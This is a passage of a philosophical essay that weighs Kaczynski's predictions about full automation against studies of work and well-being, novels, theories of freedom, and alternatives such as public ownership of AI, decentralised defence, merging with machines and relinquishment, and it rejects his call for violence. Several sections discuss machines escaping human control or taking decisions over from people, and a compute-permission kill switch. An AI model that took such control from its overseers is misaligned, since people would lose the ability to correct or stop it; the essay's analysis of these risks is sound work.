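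A German study, *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), supports this explanation. It found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives once they could call themselves retired, although they still had no job. Hetschko and colleagues think this is because nobody expects a pensioner to work. If they are right, much of the unhappiness of unemployed people comes from failing to do what others expect of them, and under full automation nobody could expect them to work.

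### What the evidence leaves open

The best evidence for Kaczynski's view comes from an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave some refugees paid work, gave others the same amount of money without work, and compared both groups with a third that got neither. Paid work improved psychological well-being far more than money alone did, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay.

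The refugee study supports the claim that people need something to do, but it counts against Kaczynski's account of what they need. In paragraph 76, he says that for people who need autonomy, an opportunity loses its value if society hands it to them, because "it still has them on a leash". The refugees benefited from work that researchers chose and gave to them.

None of these studies removes necessary work while keeping everything else the same:

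| | Were people poor? | Was it embarrassing not to work? | Did others still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | Yes | Probably | Few in the village, but most people elsewhere |
| American cash trial | Less than before | Most people with jobs kept them | Yes |
| Retirement | Mostly not | No | Yes |
| Refugee camps | Yes | Probably less than elsewhere | Few in the camps |
| Full automation under a benevolent elite | No | Probably not | No |

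Marienthal is a poor guide to life under a benevolent elite, where conditions would be better on every measure compared. Retirement is a closer match, but many pensioners feel they have earned their rest through decades of work, which someone born after full automation could never feel. Pensioners may also do things their families need, such as minding grandchildren while the parents work. The evidence suggests that many people can live well without a job if they have money, company and respect, but nobody has yet studied a society in which no one had ever been needed.

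### Usefulness in *Player Piano*

Kurt Vonnegut imagined something close to such a society in his novel *Player Piano* (1952). Machines make nearly everything, and a small class of engineers and managers runs them. Everyone else has insurance and a house full of appliances, but most of the men can only join the army or a corps that does odd jobs such as mending roads. One woman whose washing machine is broken washes her clothes in the bathtub and doesn't mind, because it gives her something to do.

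The people in the novel are comfortable but bitter, because nobody needs them. They eventually rebel and smash the machines. Soon afterwards, a crowd gathers round a broken drinks dispenser while a man happily repairs it. He has missed using his skill on something other people want, and he enjoys it too much to care that he is rebuilding what he has just fought against. His behaviour fits Kaczynski's claim, in paragraph 84, that the effort people put into technical work for its own sake is one of the most powerful forces perfecting the system.

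The unhappy citizens in the novel lack useful work but aren't poor, whereas the unemployed in Marienthal were poor too. The novel is not evidence, however, and its citizens also have low status, because the engineers still have important jobs and look down on everyone else. The citizens might simply resent being at the bottom, and that part of their unhappiness might disappear if no one had a job.

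### Danaher and the value of games

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should welcome the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people and is getting worse, partly because it puts them under the power of employers and takes over the rest of their lives. He worries more about machines taking over activities outside work. If machines make the discoveries and solve the social problems, people may become passive, and their own efforts may no longer make much difference to the world.

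Danaher's preferred answer is what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to low-stakes activities, especially games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she chooses to use a club because she wants the difficulty. Games let people develop skills, make friends, show courage and achieve something hard, even if nobody needs the result.

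Kaczynski would call all this a surrogate activity, something people take up merely to have a goal. He argues in paragraph 41 that such activities are less satisfying than real goals, and his evidence is that people who are deeply involved in them are never at rest. The scientist moves on to the next problem as soon as he has solved one, and the runner always wants to run farther. But a hunter who has eaten today must hunt again tomorrow, and Kaczynski doesn't count this against hunting. Chess also suggests that people can care about a game that machines play better, since millions of people still play it even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

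Suits himself saw that people might not be content with a life of games. At the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagines a utopia in which machines supply everything and have already answered every scientific question. Some people still build houses or do science for pleasure. Then they decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are merely playing games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better and that the old scientific problems need solving again, and they eventually outlaw the computers.

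People like these want others to need what they do, and no game can give them that, however well designed. Other people may not mind. Kaczynski himself accepts in paragraphs 78 and 79 that people differ greatly in how much they need power and autonomy, and that some find enough to strive for in pursuing status. The claim that life without work is purposeless is therefore likely to be true of some people and false of others. Danaher gives good reasons to think it is false of many, but his argument is about what makes a life go well and doesn't justify letting an elite decide which games people may play.

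### Moen on Kaczynski's standards

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen questions how Kaczynski judges well-being. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, he points out that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology but hardly any of its benefits, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski also excuses natural hardships, saying in paragraph 69 that "primitive man" could accept the risk of disease stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be equally stoical about their own troubles.

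Moen suspects that Kaczynski relies on an ethical theory that he never states or defends. Kaczynski might value nature, struggle, freedom or fulfilment for its own sake, or some mixture of these. This matters when judging the shepherds, because they would prevent much hunger, illness and early death. To show that the people in their care are worse off than hunter-gatherers, Kaczynski would have to explain why a life of struggle is worth so much more than a long and healthy one.

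One of Moen's criticisms is unfair. He reads the remark about the leash as a reply to people who say that anyone is free to live in the wild. The remark is in paragraph 76, which is about opportunities that society might create for people to go through the power process. Kaczynski discusses living in the wild in paragraph 73, where he makes the more practical point that very little wild country is left.

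But Moen is right that Kaczynski's argument depends mostly on the standard he uses. In paragraph 86, Kaczynski says he would oppose industrial society even if most people were well satisfied with it, because he considers it "demeaning" to meet one's need for power through surrogate activities. Evidence about happy pensioners or unhappy villagers therefore cannot refute or support that judgement.

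### Whether contentment needs treatment

Kaczynski expects people who are provided for by a benevolent elite to be so unhappy that they will have to be engineered, biologically or psychologically. The engineering would either remove their need for what he calls the power process, which is pursuing and reaching goals through their own effort, or redirect that need into a harmless hobby. But if many people would enjoy a life of games and friendship, most of them would not need to be engineered. Even people who dislike such a life might adjust to it on their own. The resigned families among the unemployed in Marienthal had given up most of what they once wanted, and one father, whom nobody had drugged or conditioned, said that "one can get along like this as well".

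Kaczynski also weakens his case in paragraph 147. He writes that many primitive peoples are content to sit for hours doing nothing because they are at peace with themselves, and that modern people get bored because they are not. If so, idleness alone does not make people miserable, and a society without work might cure the boredom he blames on present society.

His best argument about treatment is in paragraph 156, where he explains how something optional can become compulsory without anyone ordering it. Suppose scientists discover a harmless treatment for stress, and so many people take it that the general level of stress falls. Employers and schools can then demand more, which makes life harder for everyone who hasn't taken it. More people take it, demands increase again, and eventually few can cope without it.

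This is plausible in an economy where workers face growing demands, but much less so under a benevolent elite, which has no use for anyone's work and so no reason to increase the pressure. The elite would have a different motive for treating people, because some would object to being ruled and looked after, and it would be convenient to regard their objection as an illness. In paragraph 155, Kaczynski claims that society already tends to call any inconvenient way of thinking a sickness. A doctor who treats a depressed patient at her own request is helping her, but if he treats her because she wants a vote, he is serving the elite, even if she thanks him afterwards.

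#### Contentment in *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the most famous depiction of a society designed to keep people content. Moen compares Kaczynski's third kind of elite to the novel, in which the state grows children in bottles and conditions each one for a particular class. Adults have casual sex, organised games and a pleasant drug called soma. Nearly everyone is happy, and the state sends those who think too independently to islands.

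However, Huxley's citizens have jobs. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world, explains that technology could easily cut the working day to three or four hours. When the state tried this in Ireland, people became restless and took more soma. Like Kaczynski, Mond thinks most people cannot bear too much leisure, so the state suppresses labour-saving inventions to give the lower classes enough to do.

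Mond's other experiment went worse. The state settled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the most intelligent class, who all wanted important jobs and refused menial ones. They were soon at war with one another, and 19,000 died. The story suggests that people who never learned to want very much would be the easiest to look after, so rulers have a reason to limit what children become. A society that does this can be stable and happy because its rulers shape its citizens to fit it. Their contentment is not evidence that the arrangement is good for them, since the same method could make them content with almost anything.

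### Three ideas of freedom

Whether the people in the shepherds' care are free depends on what freedom is and on how the shepherds behave. The shepherds in paragraph 174 give treatment to anyone who is dissatisfied. Milder ones might provide food, housing and medicine and otherwise leave people alone.

| Idea of freedom | Shepherds who treat the dissatisfied | Shepherds who leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
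| Non-interference | Not free | Free |
| Power process | Not free | Free if the pursuits people choose count as real goals |
| Non-domination | Not free | Not free |

#### Non-interference

On the most familiar view, a person is free to the extent that nobody stops her from doing what she could otherwise do. Compulsory treatment plainly reduces freedom in this sense. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who defended a version of the view, argued that making people happy would not make up for the lost freedom. If freedom meant getting whatever one wants, he wrote in 1969, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them to stop wanting what he refused to give them. Berlin thought this absurd, and concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, including doors she doesn't want to go through.

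People provided for by mild rulers, whether machines or a small elite, could travel, marry, worship, write and argue as they please, with more time and money for all of it than most people have ever had. If freedom is only the absence of interference, they would be freer than most employees today, who must spend much of the week doing what somebody else tells them.

Genetic alteration before birth is harder to judge by this standard. If rulers choose genes that make a child placid, they have not stopped her from doing anything she wanted to do, because she never existed without those genes. Yet breeders make animals docile in the same way, so Kaczynski's comparison with domestic animals fits this case best.

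#### The power process

People looked after by mild shepherds could also go through the power process, provided they have real goals besides food and shelter, which they don't need to struggle for. They can set goals, make an effort, direct it themselves and often succeed. In paragraph 64, Kaczynski includes sex, love, status and even revenge among the goals that can fully satisfy the need for the power process. Shepherds who leave people alone don't take these away, and someone who spends years winning a partner or the respect of his neighbours is pursuing something he actually wants.

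Kaczynski replies in paragraph 62 that social goals take too little effort for most people. This seems doubtful, since love and friendship take many people a lot of effort. People who are provided for easily pass his test if raising children, mastering an instrument or winning a championship also count as real goals. They fail it if only survival and a few other basic drives count, but that restriction is the part of his theory with the least evidence.

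#### Non-domination

Kaczynski objects to living under anyone's power, however kindly used, and this objection does not depend on effort or goals. The philosopher Philip Pettit defended a similar idea, which he calls freedom as non-domination, in *Republicanism* (1997), drawing on a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices and nothing forces him to respect her interests.

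Pettit's main example is the slave of a kindly master. Even if the master never gives him an unwelcome order and the slave lives as he wishes until he dies, he is still a slave, because he lives this way only with his master's permission. Pettit later made the same point with Nora from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her have almost everything she wants, but under the law of the time he could refuse her any of it.

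The shepherds' wards are in the same position as Nora, and more comforts would not change this. The American cash trial is a small-scale example of such dependence. For three years, the payments gave recipients more choice about how to live, but recipients had no say over when the payments would stop.

Kaczynski thinks the citizens of large democracies are already unfree, but Pettit thinks a law can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they share control over it through elections, courts and the right to protest. A taxpayer can help vote out the government, unlike a slave whose master takes his earnings. So readers who consider themselves reasonably free today can accept Pettit's idea of freedom and conclude that a benevolent elite would take theirs away.

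Alteration also looks different from this point of view. Schools and parents shape what children want, but few people think this makes them unfree for life. Children can grow up to criticise their parents and vote to change the schools. The shepherds' wards could not change how the shepherds raise children, and if the shepherds removed the wish to try, each generation would be less likely to object than the one before. This would be an especially secure kind of lock-in, a situation that the people in it can no longer change.

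#### Does unused power matter?

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think people's freedom depends on how likely the powerful are to interfere with them. If a master will certainly never use his power, they see no good reason to say that it makes the slave less free. On this view, people whose rulers provide for them would be free if those rulers could be relied on enough not to interfere.

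It would be very hard for rulers to stay benevolent throughout a person's life. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an elite turns against the people it supports, perhaps because a new generation inherits the machines. Someone who lives for 80 years then has about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of never experiencing this. Even with a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would be only 92%. This risk alone gives people who are provided for a strong reason to want a say in how they are ruled, even if Pettit is wrong that a slave whose master is always kind is still unfree.

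Pettit also points out that people who depend on someone's goodwill flatter him, guess at his wishes, and avoid subjects that might annoy him. His power therefore limits what they do even when he never uses it. A free person, he suggests, can look others in the eye without fear or deference. The wards might sincerely like their shepherds, but they would have good reason to act as if they did even if they didn't, so the shepherds could never be quite sure.

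Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that no one could be free by Pettit's standard. In any democracy, a large enough group of citizens could join together, ignore the law and oppress the rest. If power takes away freedom even when it is unused, everyone is already unfree, with or without a benevolent elite.

Pettit's idea is more useful if domination comes in degrees. Today, millions of people would have to agree and organise to enslave their neighbours, and they would have to overcome soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Under full automation, a few shepherds might need only to agree and give the machines an order. Their wards would be far more dominated than the citizens of an ordinary democracy, even if nobody can be perfectly safe from everyone else.

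## Whether there are other outcomes

Kaczynski concedes that his list of scenarios is incomplete, so one realistic and tolerable alternative would answer him. People have suggested at least four. The public could own the machines and control them through elections, each person could control their own machines, people could merge with machines, or they could decide not to build machines that do everything better than people. Any of these would also have to last without turning into machine autonomy or elite control.

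### Shared ownership

If everyone owned part of the machines, profits could replace wages, as they might in Frase's more equal futures. In 2026, American politicians who agree on little else were considering versions of this. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of half their shares into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The plan includes dividends and money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). President Trump, who had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, was also considering public stakes in AI companies, but no legal mechanism for this existed, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI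 as Sanders wants 50%* (2026).

OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI each give the government a 5% stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, put the combined value of these stakes at about $800 billion. That is about $2,350 for each of 340 million Americans. The table compares the 5% stakes with 50% stakes in the same companies, assuming the fund pays out 4% of its value every year.

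| Public stake | Value per person | Yearly payment now | Yearly payment if the companies become 20 times as valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,350 | $94 | $1,880 |
| 50% | $23,500 | $940 | $18,800 |

Nobody could live on either payment today. After twentyfold growth, the larger stake would pay a family of four about $75,000 a year. That could be enough to live on if land and energy had not become much more expensive.

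Hill and Menke complain that Altman's fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year while their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then own nothing. Social Security alone needs another $2.6 trillion by 2032. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investment earnings now contribute more to the national budget than oil does. A permanent fund would matter even more under full automation, because a public that had sold its shares would have neither wages nor property. A one-time tax would also miss companies founded later.

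OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay returns directly to every citizen. According to The Decoder, the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing. *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also suggested new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing. These could help while companies still have employees, but fully automated companies would have none. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that Lehane's agenda did too little to keep the gains from concentrating in technology companies.

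#### Who would enforce it

Payments from a public fund are only as secure as the law behind them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but only an ordinary law set the dividend formula. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment from about $2,050 to about $1,020 to help balance the budget, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans who objected could still vote, and the dividend became a main issue in the next governor's race.

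Votes still matter in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But these voters also had jobs and paid taxes, and other people enforced the result. After full automation, votes would protect the dividends only if the machines running the state obeyed the winner of the election.

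Public ownership could also put too much power in one place. A government that owned half of the AI companies would control their machines as well as the army. If officials ran the fund and citizens only received payments, the officials would be a benevolent elite. To avoid this, citizens would need the power to replace the officials, and independent bodies would need the power to stop the officials from using the machines against citizens.

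In 2024 Altman suggested a different kind of share, a slice of computing power that each person could use, sell or give away. Its advantage over cash is that people could withhold it. If citizens held half of the country's computing power and rented it out a year at a time, a government that ignored them might lose half of its machines. A legal right would not be enough, because whoever guarded the data centres could ignore the contracts. The chips would also have to be built to work only with their owners' permission.

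Shared ownership need not lead to either of Kaczynski's cases. It could still become elite control if voters lost control of the managers, or machine autonomy if voters and managers both came to approve whatever the machines advised. Kaczynski would reject shared ownership even if it worked, since he thinks one vote among millions gives nobody freedom. Under Pettit's idea of freedom, though, a citizen who helps control the owners of the machines can be free without a job.

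### Machines under each person's control

Private machines such as cars and personal computers matter little in Kaczynski's argument, because an elite controls the large systems. His argument would not apply to a society in which no small group controlled any large system. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the best-known case for moving in that direction.

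In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He favours those that make it easier for people to protect themselves without gaining power over others, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, secure software, and tools that help people check what they read. He calls this "d/acc", where the d stands for "defensive" or "decentralised", among other things. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and may have helped its people govern themselves.

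His idea depends on how much cheaper defence is than attack. Suppose an attacker needs d units of resources to overcome one unit of defence. An elite holds most of the world's machines, and everyone else pools a share s. They can hold out if sd is at least as large as the elite's share, 1 − s, which means that

s ≥ 1/(1 + d)

If attack and defence take the same resources, people need half of all machines to defend themselves. If attack takes ten times as much, they need about 9%, and if it takes a hundred times as much, about 1%. Defensive technology could therefore protect people in a very unequal world, but not if inequality keeps growing. If the elite's share rises from 90% to 99.9%, even a hundredfold advantage for defence is not enough.

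The formula also assumes that people will pool what they have. An elite that could defeat one town at a time would face much less resistance. Decentralisation therefore still needs alliances, and these need leaders, who could themselves become an elite.

Joy feared the opposite danger, that ordinary people with powerful machines would use them to kill. He also doubted that defences would work. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a planetary immune system made of tiny machines that would destroy any dangerous self-copying ones. Joy replied that it might attack living things by mistake, and that defences of this kind would be at least as dangerous as the weapons. This is a good objection to releasing one self-copying machine to fight another, but a weak objection to air filters and vaccines, which cannot do much harm if they fail. Joy is right, though, that a defence may arrive too late,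 since one person could release a virus in a day, while fitting filters in every school might take years.

Buterin himself doubts that people could keep control for long simply by using very intelligent machines as tools. If everyone had a personal machine that negotiated, invested and voted on their behalf, people might let it make more and more of their decisions, as they do in paragraph 173. Power would then be spread widely among the machines, and their owners would have little of it. He thinks joining people's brains more closely to the machines may be the more natural way for people to keep real influence alongside superintelligence.

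### Merging with machines

Kurzweil replies to Kaczynski that people will become part of the machines. If the best minds are enhanced humans, machines cannot leave people behind or take decisions away from them. Kurzweil returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and has predicted that merging with machines will expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Implants already let some paralysed people move a computer cursor with their thoughts, but this is still far from making a computer part of human thinking.

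Joy did not believe that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be human, and he doubted that they would still be themselves. He thought that such robots "would in no sense be our children". Danny Hillis was more relaxed and said he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

They may disagree partly because merging can mean two things. If a computer runs a copy of someone's mind while she is still alive, she has not obviously gained anything, because she will still die when the copy goes on. If doctors add machine parts to her brain over many years while she keeps her memories and plans, she more plausibly survives. Joy's doubt applies more strongly to copying than to gradual change, though even gradual change could eventually produce someone she would not recognise.

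If merging makes a person a million times as intelligent, to use Kurzweil's figure, and her brain stays as it is, the brain will do only about a millionth of her thinking. The machine part will usually have better reasons for its choices, and she may not be able to follow them. The drift described in paragraph 173 could then happen inside one person. Kurzweil could reply that the machine part is also her, just as a child remains the same person when her brain grows into an adult's. That is convincing if the machine part takes on her aims as it grows. If a company has trained it to have other aims, it will strongly influence her decisions, and she will be unable to get away from it.

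Merging with machines could also produce an elite. The first people to enhance themselves would have a large advantage over the rest and could use it to stay ahead. Joy worried that genetic engineering might divide people into "several separate and unequal species", which would threaten the equality that democracy rests on, and merging carries the same risk. A rich person who had become superintelligent could need fewer assistants than any past ruler.

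Even with equal access, everybody's thoughts would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill if it could change the machine parts remotely. Merging avoids elite control only if people control their own implants, and it avoids machine autonomy only if the machine parts keep their aims. It therefore requires much of what the first two alternatives require, as well as technology that nobody has built yet.

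### Not building the machines

Joy himself proposed relinquishment, which means giving up technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. His main precedent is biological weapons. The United States unilaterally stopped developing them because it realised they took great effort to invent but were easy for other countries or terrorists to copy. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

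The 1972 treaty is a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggests, because it included no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Joy accepted that compliance would be hard to check, especially because robotics and genetic engineering have so many commercial uses that inspectors could not easily tell forbidden work from ordinary business. He called for inspections on an unprecedented scale, for scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath, and for people to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He also expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

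Recent proposals are narrower than Joy's. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Others want to slow the leading developers down, as in the 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have worked on bills to stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI releases its vague vision for reorganizing society around superintelligence*.

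A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily prevent full automation, because machines could do all productive work more cheaply than people without being far more intelligent than people in every field. A ban might therefore reduce the danger of machine autonomy and still leave a small group owning everything. A moratorium on data centres would slow both superintelligence and full automation, but only in the country that adopted it.

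#### The objection from competition

The usual objection is that whoever stops will lose to whoever continues. Lehane, for example, warned that widespread restrictions on data centres could make the United States less competitive. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build such machines, and the results are worth these invented amounts to the first country, with the same amounts applying to the second.

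| | The other country stops | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 10 | 0 |
| This country builds | 12 | 4 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. They both build and get 4, although they could have had 10.

The result changes if the builders might lose control of their machines. Suppose a country that builds has a 25% chance of losing control and being left with nothing. Building alone is then worth 9 on average, less than the 10 that each country gets if both stop. In this example, a country prefers to stop if the risk is above one in six and it trusts the other to stop too.

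Trust is still necessary. With a 25% risk, a country that stops gains 1 if its rival also stops, but loses 3 if its rival secretly builds. It will stop only if it thinks the chance of its rival cheating is below 25%, so whether an agreement holds could depend on inspections.

Kaczynski's two cases therefore have opposite effects on the chances of an agreement. If people expect the machines to end up in control, nobody has much reason to win the race. If they expect a human elite to control the machines, the winner could gain enormous power, and each leader negotiating the agreement might hope to be in that elite.

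#### Checking and lasting

AI may be easier to inspect than biology. People can hide a small laboratory in an ordinary building, but at present the most advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips that very few factories can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. This advantage might not last. If better methods halved the number of chips needed each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years.

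In January 2025, Buterin suggested requiring every large AI chip to get fresh permission each week from several international bodies. In an emergency, they could withhold permission and quickly cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The permission would apply to all the chips or to none, so officials could not exempt their friends' machines from a shutdown. This rule is a sensible protection against elite control, since whoever enforced an ordinary ban might keep the forbidden machines for themselves.

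A pause of a year or two is an alternative to Kaczynski's outcomes only if people use the time well, for example to write rules into the machines that run the state or to give the public a lasting share of ownership. A permanent ban would not need these measures, but every current and future government would have to keep it.

Kaczynski would not think relinquishment made people free either, because it would leave them with their present jobs and large organisations, which he already condemned. But most people do not regard their present lives as a catastrophe, and anyone who agrees with them can prefer this outcome to all the outcomes in his argument.

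### Kaczynski's case for collapse

Kaczynski concluded that people should destroy industrial society. Even someone who accepted his account of full automation would need three more premises to reach that conclusion: that every outcome he describes would almost certainly be bad, that no alternative could work, and that the deaths from a collapse would be a lesser evil.

The manifesto does not support the first of these, because its predictions about survival are so hedged. Kaczynski was much less cautious later. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, a foreword to a collection of his writings, he says that continued progress "will certainly" bring disaster, either physical ruin or a degraded and servile life. He cites Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner to show that this opinion is not eccentric. All three feared disaster, but that does not mean they thought it was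 certain. Joy ended his essay optimistic that people would confront the dangers. He also quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, which is frightening but still leaves a good chance of survival.

Moen points out in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that this certainty fits badly with Kaczynski's view of history. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski argues that no society can accurately predict its own behaviour over any considerable time. Yet he is sure that industrial society will end in extinction or in something like *Brave New World*, and Moen finds no argument that these are the only possible outcomes. Kaczynski could reply that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it, as an engineer may know that a rusting bridge will fall but not when. But the engineer's prediction is based on experience with other bridges,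 and there is no such experience of societies after full automation.

#### Whether alternatives can work

In the foreword, Kaczynski accepts that people can decide what to do with a particular piece of technology. He denies that they can control technology's overall development or long-term effects, so he thinks reform is useless. This claim is too strong, since people did restrain nuclear power and ozone-destroying chemicals. Those efforts only partly succeeded, but his conclusion requires that no similar effort could work for AI.

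The four alternatives could also support one another. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that all would fail would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Their chances are not independent, since fierce competition could make all four fail at once, but someone who is pessimistic about each one can still be far from certain that they will all fail.

Kaczynski's argument against reform also applies to his own revolution. Moen notes that every country would have to give up industry at about the same time, because any that kept it would dominate the rest. A worldwide agreement to limit a few kinds of AI would be much easier to achieve. Kaczynski also expects his revolutionaries to use modern technology to win and then renounce it. By his own theory of competition, the revolutionary groups most likely to survive would be the ones that kept using it.

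Moen adds that to stop anyone from rebuilding industry, the revolutionaries would have to eliminate advanced scientific knowledge, which would mean imprisoning, brainwashing or killing the people who had it. That would take an elite with great power over everybody else. Kaczynski himself says in paragraph 212 of the manifesto that industrial society might eventually develop again, but that there is no use worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away.

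#### The deaths

Kaczynski admits in paragraph 167 that a collapse would cause great suffering, and that a sudden one would kill many people because the world's population could not feed itself without advanced technology. He argues that a larger and more advanced system would cause an even worse disaster later.

The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has more than eight billion now. Suppose small farms could feed three billion, because today's farmers know more and have better crops than farmers did in 1800. If the collapse came quickly, about five billion people would die, or more than 60% of everyone alive. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths could then prefer collapse only if continued progress had more than a 60% chance of killing everybody. That is twice Leslie's lower figure, and far above the 10% that Hubinger gave as a minimum for the next decade. The comparison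 also assumes that a revolution would be certain to succeed, when a failed attempt would kill people without preventing anything.

Someone who cares about future generations might accept a lower threshold, because extinction would prevent those generations from living. But if the survivors rebuilt industry, they would face the same danger again, and billions of people would have died only to postpone it.

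Kaczynski writes in paragraph 168 that freedom and dignity matter more to many people than a long life, and that dying for a cause may be better than living a long but empty one. His case therefore does not depend on the number of deaths. Moen thinks this explains why Kaczynski recommends a revolution that he may not expect to succeed. If life in industrial society has almost no value, fighting that society is like trying to escape from a concentration camp, where even a small chance of success is worth the risk.

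The comparison fails because prisoners in a camp want to get out. Most people do not want industrial society to collapse, and Kaczynski says he would oppose industrial society even if they were well satisfied with it. A person may risk his own life for freedom, but that gives him no right to risk other people's. Kaczynski's own definition of freedom further weakens his case, since it includes control over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, and his revolutionaries would take that control away from billions of people without asking them.

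Moen concludes that people must reject Kaczynski's call for revolution and terrorism unless somebody can defend his standards or reach the same conclusion without them. He takes the underlying worries seriously, and notes that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour improving human beings by technology, share some of them. Both recommend research on threats to humanity's survival, stronger institutions and more international cooperation. Savulescu also supports more surveillance and "moral enhancement", which is making people more cooperative and less aggressive by social and perhaps biological means. Moen finds these ideas far more promising than Kaczynski's. However, surveillance and moral enhancement should worry anyone who fears the good shepherds, because rulers could easily decide that opposing their rule was uncooperative.

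### Violence against technology

Kaczynski's bombings did not bring industrial society any closer to collapse, but his ideas still attract readers. Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, calls the manifesto one of the most widely read political texts since *The Communist Manifesto*. Luigi Mangione, who Sagar says shot and killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, had reviewed Kaczynski's ideas online in January of that year. According to Sagar, Mangione objected in his private journal to Kaczynski's choice of victims, not to killing people. Sagar accepts that probably nobody will ever know how much Kaczynski influenced him.

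Sagar blames a hubristic kind of scientific reasoning, and thinks something has gone badly wrong with any worldview that is only a few premises away from Kaczynski's. This argument is incomplete, because a few premises can determine whether someone campaigns peacefully or commits murder. Joy shared several of Kaczynski's premises but proposed treaties and professional ethics. Sagar's point is still a useful warning to people who feel sure that AI will ruin everything. Anyone whose reasoning leads to violence should suspect a mistake in it long before trusting the conclusion.

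GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, from those who add hostility to technology to an existing cause. The political scientist Mauro Lubrano has found such hostility among anarchists, environmental extremists and fascists. GNET also cites a study of American adults that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence. This does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who already approve of violence may be more fearful in general. Most people who tell a researcher that violence can be justified also never commit any.

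GNET also says that many complaints about technology are legitimate, so treating every critic of AI as a potential terrorist would be unfair and probably make critics angrier. People who promote AI may share some responsibility for anti-tech extremism. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Kaczynski likewise told his readers that nobody could steer technology, and he used this claim to justify murder.

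## Which outcome is worse, and whether one leads to the other

Kaczynski did not say whether rule by machines or rule by a small elite would be worse. He thought ordinary people would lose their freedom either way, which was enough for his argument. Anyone who hopes to avoid both has more reason to compare them, because some precautions against either one make the other more likely.

The table makes a rough comparison and gives the assumption behind each entry.

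| | Machine autonomy | Elite control |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | More likely, if people cannot control machines far more capable than themselves | More likely, if machines reliably obey their owners |
| Survival | Worse chance, if training fails to make machines care about people | Better chance, if the rulers want other people around |
| Freedom | Lost, if nobody can overrule the machines | Lost, if nobody can remove the rulers |
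| Reversibility | Very hard to reverse, if machines stay more capable than people | Easier to reverse, if rulers still age, quarrel and need helpers |

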